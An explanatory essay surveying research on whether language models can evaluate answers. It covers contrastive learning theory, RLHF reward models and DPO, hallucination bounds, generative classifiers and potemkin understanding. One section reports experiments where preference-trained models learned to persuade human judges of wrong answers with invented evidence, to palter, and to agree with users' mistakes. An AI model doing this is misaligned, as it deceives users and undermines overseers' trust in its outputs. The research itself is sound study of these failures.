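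In a weaker form of training data, the learner sees two items and knows that exactly one is valid, but not which. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) worked out what a learner can do with such pairs alone in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*. A pair can be as informative as a label. In the integer example, if exactly one of −8 and 2 belongs to the target, it must be 2, because every candidate that contains −8 also contains 2. The learner can therefore conclude that −8 is not a member and that the model that can produce every integer is wrong. If the target is all integers, however, no such pairs exist.

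For other lists, a pair gives less information than a single valid example. If the target is either the even numbers or the odd numbers, one valid example identifies it. The pairs 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and 4 and 5 fit both candidates because each contains one even and one odd number. A learner that sees only these pairs cannot identify the target or reliably produce a member of it. Li, Jiang and colleagues prove that, for countable lists of infinite sets in which every set omits at least one item, error-free pairs allow identification in strictly fewer cases than valid examples do.

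Mistakes in the data change the comparison between single examples and pairs. Take again a target that includes every positive whole number except one. If even one example can be false, the adversary can list all the numbers, and that list fits every candidate. But each correct pair contains a member and a non-member, so it must include the missing number, which is the only non-member. The learner can find it by choosing the number that is absent from the fewest pairs, and this works for any finite number of false pairs. If an adversary can keep inserting false pairs forever, however rarely, no learner can reliably tell any two candidates apart.

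Karbasi and colleagues present their theorem as support for reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the theorem proves less than that. Li, Jiang and colleagues treat comparisons of which item is better as a separate case from their pairs. Preferring one answer to another doesn't establish that the preferred one is true or that the other is false.

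## The case that preference training rewards convincing answers

The argument is that preference training rewards a chatbot for writing answers that look right to raters, without giving it practice in judging answers. Unlike next-token prediction, preference training does involve judging, because every example records which of two responses a person or a model preferred. It could therefore supply the practice in judging that pretraining lacks if the chatbot compared the responses itself, but on this argument the raters do that and the chatbot only writes them.

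### Where the judging happens

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the judge is the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe how developers usually build it. They take a copy of the language model after instruction tuning, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train this copy on people's choices to lower the following loss:

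loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where r is the reward model's score. The σ term is the probability that the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. As in next-token prediction, the loss is low when the model expected what people did, and it has no term for whether they were right.

Suppose one response to the ticket problem is terse and gives the correct answer, 106 dollars, while another is nicely laid out and gives 96. A rater in a hurry picks the second. If the reward model scored the terse response 1.0 and the polished one 0.5, it gave the rater's choice a probability of 38%, for a loss of 0.97. Training might move the scores to 0.6 and 1.4, which raises the probability to 69% and lowers the loss to 0.37. The reward model now predicts this rater's choice better, but it scores the wrong answer above the correct one.

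When developers then train the language model against these scores, they maximize

average reward − β × drift

where the drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(new probability / starting probability) over the responses that the new model writes. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from giving one high-scoring answer every time. Suppose the starting model ends in 106 60% of the time and in 96 the rest of the time, and β is 1:

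| | Responses ending in 96 | Average reward | Drift | Reward minus drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Best model under this objective | 60% | 1.08 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Model that always answers 96 | 100% | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.48 |

With β at 0.5, the best model would answer 96 77% of the time.

Real datasets contain ratings from many people, most of whom would catch this mistake. The argument holds only if there are errors that many raters miss, or a style that many of them like too much.

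Developers usually leave the reward model out of the finished product, so it plays no part in the reply when a user asks a chatbot to check an essay.

### A judge inside the language model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate network. Rafailov and colleagues start from the best possible model under the objective above and work backward to the reward that would have produced it:

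r(response) = β log [π(response | prompt) / π_ref(response | prompt)]

Here π is the probability under the trained model and π_ref is the probability under the starting model. The full formula has another term, which depends only on the prompt and cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. In the ticket example, training raised the probability of the wrong response from 40% to 60% and lowered that of the right one from 60% to 40%. With β = 1, their implicit rewards are about 0.4 and −0.4. These differ by about 0.8, which matches the gap between the scores of 1.4 and 0.6.

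DPO puts this formula into the reward model's loss and trains the language model directly on that loss. The paper's subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model". If that is right, the language model itself has learned to judge answers, and we can ask how well it judges them.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often preference-trained models give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. On one dataset, four open models of the time did so for only 40% to 42% of pairs. Preferred responses tend to be longer, and every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text, but adjusting for length raised the figures only to 53% or 54%. Perfect training would have produced figures between 73% and 99%, taking the median over different values of β.

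DPO rewards a model for raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model, so the loss can fall while the rejected response remains more probable. Suppose the starting model makes the rejected response e³⁰ times as probable as the preferred one, which can easily happen with texts of several hundred tokens. With β = 0.1, the preferred response becomes more probable only when the loss on that pair has fallen from 0.69 to below 0.05. In one training run, Chen and colleagues found that DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered pairs by the time the model began to overfit.

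These numbers are weaker evidence about how well models judge answers than they seem. Chen and colleagues point out that the numbers are based on raw probability, while the implicit reward is the change in probability since the start of training. The implicit reward can therefore rank a pair of answers correctly even when the raw probabilities don't.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* tests the implicit reward itself. The researchers trained two kinds of reward model from the same language models, on the same pairs and with the same loss. One kind had an added scoring layer, and the other used the DPO formula. After training on general chat preferences, they ranked new pairs with these accuracies:

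| Test pairs | Scoring layer | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The researchers attribute the implicit reward's weakness to its dependence on particular words. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the preferred response, but a paraphrase of that response can become no more probable, or even less. In a small controlled test, models learned to prefer four responses that expressed agreement over four that expressed disagreement. The scoring layer and the implicit reward both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the scoring layer was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time.

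The scoring layer takes as input the network's internal representation of the whole response, which reflects the response's meaning. The same network and data can produce a good judge or a poor one, depending on how the developer obtains the verdict from the network. But the scoring layer isn't always better, as the results on mathematics and code show.

### Wrong answers that people approve

If raters reward what looks right, preference training should make wrong answers harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with either a reward model built for this task or a general one built from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of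 two models. In a programming task, they rewarded the model for passing each problem's two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

The judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 programming students, who had ten minutes. They saw answers from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
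|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The judges did not put in less effort, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. After training, the reading model gave more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence for its wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests that the programmers tried. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded actual correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

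Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later went through the code and found serious problems with the reading task. The training program had cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward models were given only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the story. Under these conditions a model can learn to sound right but not to be right.

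Chandna and colleagues repeated the training against the general reward model with a newer language model, full stories for both the model and its judge, and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% (chance level) to 72%. When they truncated the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell while its reward rose. Missing text therefore explains why the original model didn't improve, but doesn't by itself explain why its accuracy fell as its reward rose.

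The criticism is limited too, because Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. They also accept that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their criticism applies less to the programming result, although about a third of the problem descriptions there were also cut short. That experiment's reward was a fixed rule, though, so it isn't direct evidence about learned preferences. The evidence still shows that a model trained against a judge who can't check the facts learns to persuade, but it is unclear how much this happens when the judge can check them.

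*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives some support from another setting. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

All these experiments measure what models write. A model that argues well for a wrong answer might still be able to recognize that the answer is wrong. Wen and colleagues looked for signs of this with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe was almost perfect at detecting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to produce it, but hardly better than guessing on their own models. Because they might have found signs with another method, this result is only weak evidence that their models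 could not recognize wrong answers.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary exam grading, like raters' tastes, can reward false confidence. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting doubt. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting doubt.

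Their remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering pays only when the chance of being right is above t. For a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its formula.)

| Chance of being right | "I don't know" | Guess, no penalty | Guess, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 |

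*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) applies the same idea to training instead of testing. It adds a penalty of λ for wrong answers to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ). This kind of training usually sets λ to zero.

The arithmetic is correct, but it affects a model only to the extent that developers train or select models for such scores. It also has more to do with whether a model reports its uncertainty than with whether it can detect it. A model that correctly estimates that it has a 30% chance of being right still gets the best possible score under the usual grading by guessing. So we should expect chatbots to overstate their confidence, but this doesn't imply that they are bad at judging answers they are shown.

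Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI result that fits this reading. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options in multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those options were correct, but afterward they matched less closely. In this case, next-token prediction had produced a good estimate of the model's own reliability, and the later training made it worse.

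### What rejected answers can teach

Defenders of preference training can point out that it shows the model bad answers next to good ones, which plain text rarely does. The theory of contrasting pairs gives some reason to expect this to help. Chen and colleagues found that training on the preferred responses alone hardly improved a model's rankings. This is unsurprising, because such training doesn't show the model what makes the other responses worse.

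*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* gives the clearest evidence that preference pairs can teach a model to judge answers. The researchers trained a small model on pairs of routes through a network, where only one route in each pair was a valid Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every point once. On new networks, the model's implicit reward picked the valid route 99.3% of the time, but the model could not generate a single valid route. Preference training left it better at judging than at producing, the opposite of an evaluation deficit.

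But that judgment exists only as a comparison of probabilities under two versions of the model. If a user asked this model whether a route was valid, it would have to write "yes" or "no", and nothing in the experiment trained it to answer such questions. The training process can contain judgments, and the network can even absorb them, without the model learning to state them.

Developers can train this directly. The same paper describes a reward model that is asked whether a response is good, with its probability of writing "Yes" used as the score. The main findings about the scoring layer also held for this version.

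Ordinary preference data also contains a request for a verdict whenever a user makes a claim. If someone writes "I think the answer is Sydney, but I'm not sure", any useful reply has to judge that answer. Raters' choices between replies then train the model's verdicts, and can make them more or less accurate.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied when this makes a model agree more with users' mistakes. If the starting model agrees with a given mistake with probability p, optimizing the reward changes that probability by

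p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/β) over the agreeing and the correcting responses, and Z is the average over all responses. Agreement grows when m₁ is larger than m₀, and it grows most when the starting model is undecided. With the scores from the ticket example, 1.4 for agreeing and 0.6 for correcting, a model that agreed 40% of the time would move to 60%, but one that agreed 1% of the time would move only to about 2%.

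Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated and scored 64 responses that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made agreement with the mistake more common on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and made corrections more common on the rest.

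So the reward pushed the model toward correct verdicts on most questions. But after full reinforcement learning, the model agreed with users' mistakes more often overall than it had before.

Raters may favor agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that the bias toward agreement is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. They have not tested this, but it would apply to Chatbot Arena, where users rate the responses to their own prompts.

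## The case that a good generator already contains an evaluator

In the arguments so far, judging is an extra skill that training may or may not supply. On the rival account, a good generator must already contain an evaluator.

### Judging as a kind of prediction

The argument is strongest for a density model, which assigns a probability to every possible text. A perfect one would give each text the probability that people write it. To predict a teacher's marks on homework or a competent reader's verdict on a new proof, it would seem to need to find any flaws in the work. We could then get its judgment of the proof by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the proof followed by "correct" and to the proof followed by "incorrect".

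Take the ticket solution that ends in 96 dollars, and suppose that a density model of marked homework gives these invented probabilities:

| | Marked "correct" | Marked "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all marked solutions | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Probability of this exact solution among them | 1 in a trillion | 20 in a trillion |
| Product | 0.7 in a trillion | 6 in a trillion |

Any exact wording is very improbable, but only the ratio matters. Bayes' rule gives

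p(incorrect | solution) = p(incorrect) × p(solution | incorrect) / p(solution) = 6 / (0.7 + 6) ≈ 0.90

so the model's judgment is that the solution is 90% likely to be wrong.

A language model can predict different verdicts for different kinds of writers, which partly answers the complaint that next-token prediction teaches it to copy whatever verdicts people write, including bad ones. Suppose casual commenters catch a particular mistake 60% of the time and teachers catch it 98%. A perfect density model would give "incorrect" a probability of 60% in a comment thread and 98% on a teacher's marking sheet. A user can ask for the teacher's verdict, though the model would still repeat any mistakes teachers make.

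No real model is perfect, and a model that is nearly perfect on average could still be useless as a judge. Suppose that one token in a million is a teacher's verdict of this kind. A model that gives every such verdict a probability of 50% instead of 98% has an average loss only 0.0000006 higher per token. The argument therefore needs a link between writing and judging that also holds for imperfect models.

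### A bound that links writing errors to judging errors

Kalai and colleagues prove such a link. They consider a finite set of plausible texts, each either valid or an error, and assume that all the training text is valid. The generation error is the probability that the model writes an error.

To measure judging, they use a test in which half the items are valid texts, as common in the test as they are in real text. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random. The model's probabilities serve as the judge, which accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. The classification error is the share of the test that this judge gets wrong. The theorem is

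generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid texts and |E| the number of errors. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it accepts and the share of real text that they make up.

Suppose the texts state the birthdays of ten people, all mentioned equally often and in a fixed format. Ignoring leap years, there are 10 valid texts and 3,640 errors, so |V|/|E| is 1/364. A model has learned eight of the birthdays and spreads its guesses for the other two evenly over the year.

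Each guess has a probability of 1/3,650, just below the threshold of 1/3,640. The judge therefore accepts the eight birthdays that the model has learned and rejects everything about the other two people, including their true birthdays. It misclassifies a fifth of the valid half of the test, so its classification error is 0.10. Because the accepted texts make up 80% of both the model's output and real text, δ is 0. By the theorem, the model's error rate must be at least 19.7%, and its actual rate is 19.9%. With the same classification error and a δ of 0.01, the minimum would be about 18.7%.

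The factor of 2 comes from how each kind of judging mistake shows up in the model's writing:

1. If the judge accepts an error, that error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. But the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error.
2. If the judge rejects valid texts, they make up twice as large a share of real text as of the test. When δ is small, the model must give the rejected texts about that much probability in total. The valid ones can absorb at most |V|/|E| of it, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest goes to errors.

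Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the accepted texts made up 80% of real text but the model gave them a total probability of only 70%, it could lower its loss by raising all their probabilities by the same factor. Later training with a different objective can make δ large, which fits the finding that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

We can also read the theorem backward:

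classification error ≤ (generation error + |V|/|E| + δ) / 2

With the same ratio and a δ of 0.01, a model that writes errors 2% of the time has a classification error of at most 1.6%. So a well-calibrated model that rarely errs must contain a good classifier. Kalai and colleagues conclude that generating valid text is in some sense harder than recognizing it. They don't assume any particular architecture, or even that the model predicts one token at a time.

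The argument requires calibration. A model that always states the same one of ten correct birthdays never errs, but its judge rejects the other nine, which gives a classification error of 45%. The theorem allows this because the model gives all its probability to a text that makes up only a tenth of real text, so δ is 0.9.

### Where the bound stops

The test is easier than most real judging because it uses random errors, while a model's own mistakes are often texts to which it assigns high probability. Suppose the model gives the right date for nine of the ten birthdays and puts all its probability on one wrong date for the tenth. Its judge gets about 95% of the test right, since a random error is almost never that particular date. But a tenth of what the model writes is false, and the judge accepts all of those false statements. Clean training text would tend to correct such a mistake,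 but real corpora repeat some errors many times.

But when the model is guessing among many dates, the judge rejects every wrong guess. Low probability is therefore a useful sign that an answer is a guess, but high probability is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

The bound also becomes useless when there are few possible errors. For a true-or-false question |V|/|E| is 1, which makes the minimum generation error zero or less. Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for questions with exactly one right answer among C options:

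generation error ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × lowest possible classification error

The last term is the lowest classification error that any model of the same type could achieve with any threshold. The paper's example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. It must choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He". It can use only the words "out of", so it can't tell which ending fits. Its classification error and generation error are both at least one half.

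Another limitation is that this judge compares a probability with a threshold. The model's written answer to "Is this right?" may not match the result of that comparison, as with the model that ranked routes through a network.

The comparison also gets harder when a fact has many possible wordings, since each wording receives only part of the probability. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) therefore measure calibration over facts instead of words. They point out that trigram models are well calibrated from word to word but write mostly gibberish.

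Kalai and Vempala also explain why likely text need not be true. Their example is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but almost every post of this kind that a model invented would be false. For arbitrary facts like this, which can't be inferred from a general rule, they prove that a calibrated model's error rate is at least close to the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If half the lunch posts in the corpus state facts found nowhere else, at least about half of the lunch posts the model generates will be false.

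They find no such statistical limit for facts that follow from rules, such as 572 < 120,523. So the case for a hidden evaluator is stronger for mathematics than for trivia. If the training text doesn't settle a fact, a model can at best recognize that it doesn't know the fact, however well it predicts text.

A more ambitious version of the argument uses no threshold and treats the model's probabilities as a measure of quality. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a proof that any model trained by next-token prediction already contains a general reward model. The proof uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their actions, and it assumes that the training text comes from nearly optimal experts. This assumes much of what the argument needs to show, because if experts wrote the whole corpus, likely text would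 mostly be good text. A corpus that contains errors, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, doesn't meet this condition.

High-quality training text doesn't entirely solve the problem. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) analyzes a reward equal to each token's log-probability under a model trained on good examples of the desired writing. This reward favors trivial text. Even a model trained only on good writing can assign a higher probability to an obvious sentence than to an insightful one.

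### Narrow and broad generators

The claim that a good generator contains an evaluator is compatible with the theorems about learning in the limit, in which a learner can generate valid items forever without being able to detect another model's errors. The theorems require only that the learner produce some valid items, while Kalai and colleagues assume a model that roughly matches the distribution of real text. Like the model that has learned one birthday, a learner that always outputs one more than the largest integer shown so far never errs, but its outputs don't show whether −4 is valid.

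Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, define a learner as generating with breadth if its generator can eventually produce every valid item it hasn't yet seen. They proved that a learner can't achieve breadth while avoiding invalid items unless it can identify the target from a list of candidates. The proof requires a way to check whether the generator could ever produce a given item, and they showed that such a check exists for every generator that writes one token at a time, including current language models.

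The proof uses the generator as an evaluator. Suppose a learner had a generator that could produce exactly the valid integers. It could find out whether −4 is valid by checking whether the generator can produce −4. By repeating this for more and more numbers, it could work out the target, which we know is impossible for that list. So a generator that is both broad and error-free contains an evaluator, which is why a learner can't always get such a generator from valid examples.

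This supports the half of the density-model argument that says a perfect generator would be able to judge, but correct text alone may not be enough to train one. Kalavasis and colleagues show that breadth without errors becomes possible for every countable list if the learner also sees labeled invalid items. They take this as a reason to expect feedback after pretraining to help.

Letting the generator miss a finite number of valid items doesn't remove the impossibility, at least for generators that eventually stop changing. Allowing occasional mistakes helps more:

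- Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, let a learner keep making mistakes as long as their frequency falls toward zero. This can increase how much of the target it covers when the adversary never reveals a large part of it.
- *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) adds a requirement that the learner cover the target in a timely way. Mistakes then make breadth possible, and the learner can make them rare but can't eliminate them.
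- Panigrahi and colleagues find a strict hierarchy among uncountable collections, in which what a learner can generate depends on both the permitted rate of mistakes and the required breadth.

A useful model only has to match the target approximately. *PAC Learning to Sample* measures the match by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same set of texts. If a generator is within 0.05 of the uniform distribution over valid texts, at most 5% of its outputs are invalid and it misses at most 5% of the valid texts. For texts of a fixed length, a learner can always get this close with enough random valid examples and unlimited computing time.

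One of the paper's methods gets there by building a judge, even though the learner starts with no invalid examples:

1. Find a rule that accepts all the valid examples. It may also accept far too much else.
2. Generate random texts that the rule accepts. If the rule is much too broad, nearly all of them are invalid, so the learner can use them as negative examples.
3. Find another rule that accepts the valid examples and rejects the new ones. Keep only texts that both rules accept, which at least halves the number of accepted texts with high probability.
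4. Repeat until the accepted set isn't much larger than the target, then use the valid examples to refine it further.

The finished generator proposes texts and discards those that the learned rule rejects, so it contains an evaluator by design. The method is fast only if the learner has quick ways to find suitable rules and to sample texts that several rules all accept. A language model doesn't have to work this way, because it can learn to write valid text without a separate step for rejecting invalid text.

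### Generating a text and computing its probability

Using a generator as a judge in this way also requires computing the probability of a given text. *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) showed that this can be much harder than generating a text. The paper distinguishes a generator, which turns random bits into samples, from an evaluator, which returns the probability of a given string but not whether the string is true.

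Suppose a program tosses three fair coins, A, B and C, and prints two digits. The first digit is 1 if A or B is heads and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if B or C is heads and 0 otherwise. Generating an output takes three tosses. To find the probability of "11", we have to count the outcomes that produce it, which are 5 of the 8 possible.

When there are many coins and each output depends on up to three of them, this counting can be #P-hard. It is then as hard as counting all the solutions to certain logic puzzles, a problem with no known fast method. Kearns and colleagues nevertheless found an efficient way to learn the exact wiring of such programs from their outputs. A learner can therefore have a perfect generator but no practical way to compute the probability of its outputs.

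Conversely, Naor proved in *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* (1996) that for some distributions, a learner can efficiently find an evaluator but not even an approximate generator. Digital signatures, which are easy to check but hard to forge, suggest how this can happen. The ability to generate therefore doesn't guarantee the ability to evaluate, or vice versa, unless computing time is unlimited.

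Language models avoid the problem that Kearns and colleagues found because of how they write. Tewari (2025), in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, explains that they use the chain rule of probability:

p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

The model computes these probabilities before it picks each token, so there are no hidden random choices to sum over. Multiplying the six word probabilities for the earlier sentence about Canberra gives 0.00000012, or about 1 in 8 million.

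But this works only for one exact text. If a model reasons before it answers, the probability that it answers "106 dollars" is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to that answer. These chains play the same role as the hidden coins, and in practice we can only estimate the sum by sampling.

A model has no similar shortcut for judging whether an answer is true. It can compute in one step the probability that "incorrect" follows a proof, but the reader whose verdict it is predicting may have needed hours to find the flaw. Kalai and Vempala make a related point about books, which an author could in principle output one word at a time, even though writing one takes many revisions. A perfect density model would have to do all of that work when computing its next-token probabilities. Building such a model with limited computation may be impossible, even with unlimited training text.

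### Turning a generator into a classifier

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested the Bayes' rule approach on real data. An ordinary classifier learns p(label | input), whereas a generative classifier learns p(input | label). The generative classifier then multiplies that probability by how common the label is and picks the label with the highest result. For text, the researchers put the label before each passage and trained a small language model to predict the passage. To classify a new passage, they ran the model once with each label and chose the label that gave the passage the highest probability.

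The experiments used five benchmarks that penalize shortcuts. In one, the classifier must say whether a person in a photo has blond hair, and the training set contains very few blond men. An ordinary classifier can do well by relying on gender, but then it fails on blond men. The generative classifiers beat all four conventional methods on every benchmark when tested on cases where shortcuts fail or on data from new sources. Their lead over the best conventional method ranged from half a percentage point on the hair task to 46 points on a bird-recognition task.

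Li and colleagues' explanation for this is that once a shortcut gives the right label for most examples, an ordinary classifier has almost no loss left on them and learns little more from them. A generative classifier has to predict the entire input, so it keeps learning from those examples.

The most relevant comparison used online comments that people had labeled as toxic or not. The researchers trained the same type of language model in three ways:

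| What the model learned to predict | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Only the label, after reading the comment | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| The comment, then the label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| The comment, after reading the label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Learning to write the comments made no real difference when the label came last. This counts against the idea that learning to produce text automatically improves judgment of it. A language model judging a solution also usually follows the order in the middle row, reading the solution first and then writing a verdict.

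A perfect density model would make the same judgments whichever order it learned, because Bayes' rule converts one into the other. The large difference between the last two rows shows that these models are far from that ideal. It also suggests that a generator can contain useful information about labels that we would miss if we asked for the label at the end.

Overall accuracy was 12 points lower when the label came first. In experiments with simple artificial data, neither approach was always better. When the researchers made the reliable clue noisier, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one on both familiar and unfamiliar cases. The language models had only about 42 million parameters, and they judged whether comments were toxic, not whether answers were correct. Li and colleagues suggest trying the label-first approach on reasoning tasks, but haven't done so.

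## The case that models imitate surface patterns, and the replies

The accounts so far treat a model's good answers as a sign of real ability. Skeptics reply that a model can produce both fluent answers and confident verdicts by reproducing patterns in the wording of its training text, without understanding what the words are about.

### Form without meaning

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate with it. Understanding is working out that intent from the expression. Someone who says "Open the window!" is referring to a particular window and wants it opened, but a text corpus contains only the sentence. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only to predict text can't learn meaning, however much text it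 is trained on.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to fit the conversation. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it can send "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that. When a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to send.

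The octopus's reply about the catapult is an evaluation. A may well accept it, although the octopus has no way to tell whether the catapult would work.

Bender and Koller also tried a real model, OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. They gave it the words "Three plus five equals" five times, and it continued with seven, six, ten, five and, once, no number. They argued that solving the problem was beyond any pure language model.

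Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, gave the view its best-known name. They describe a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language by their probabilities, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". They argue that the text seems coherent because readers automatically look for an intention behind words.

Neither paper is mainly about judging answers, but the view implies that a model produces a verdict the same way it produces any other text. A stochastic parrot shown the ticket solution that ends in 96 dollars would write "correct" or "incorrect" depending on which word usually follows solutions that look like it. Numbered steps and a clear last line probably appear more often in correct solutions, so the parrot might well write "correct".

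There is some early evidence that models judge by such cues. BERT, a Google language model, had scored surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. In an experiment that Bender and Koller cite, Niven and Kao added negated versions of the test items so that the telltale words appeared equally often with each answer, and BERT's score fell to chance.

### Correct definitions, wrong applications

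Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar weakness in chatbots. Their starting point is that exams work for people because people tend to misunderstand a concept in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake.

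To state this formally, let f(x) be 1 if someone counts the text x as a valid use of the concept and 0 if not, and let f* be the correct version. A small set of questions S is a "keystone" if, for every f that a person might have,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S ⟹ f = f*

A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages, if it answers a keystone correctly but its interpretation of the concept, f, still differs from the correct one, f*. Such a model has passed a test that no person could pass without understanding the concept.

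The main experiment used a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and got 94.2% of the definitions right. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to classify examples, write an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. In a separate test, models wrote an example or a counterexample and later judged, without seeing the earlier exchange, whether it was a true example.

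The researchers double the error rates on yes-or-no tasks so that a score of 1 means guessing. Without the doubling, the results look like this:

| | Examples misclassified | Failures at writing | Failures at editing | Verdicts that contradict the model's own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
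| All models tested | 27.5% | 40% | 40% | 11% |

Models that could define a concept still misclassified more than a quarter of the examples, and they failed even more often at writing and editing. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because guessing would get half the classifications right, but they don't suggest that the models were especially weak at judging. The clearest gap is between defining a concept and using it. That fits the surface-pattern view, because textbooks and websites repeat definitions many times, while handling a new example takes more than repeating a familiar sentence.

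When a model rejects its own example, it may be judging well. In the paper's opening illustration, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, writes lines that don't rhyme, and then recognizes that they don't. Models can also reject correct answers. In another test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. Claude correctly stated that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but then marked this answer wrong. About 31% of the grades in that test differed from what the researchers expected, but this figure includes errors in both answering and grading.

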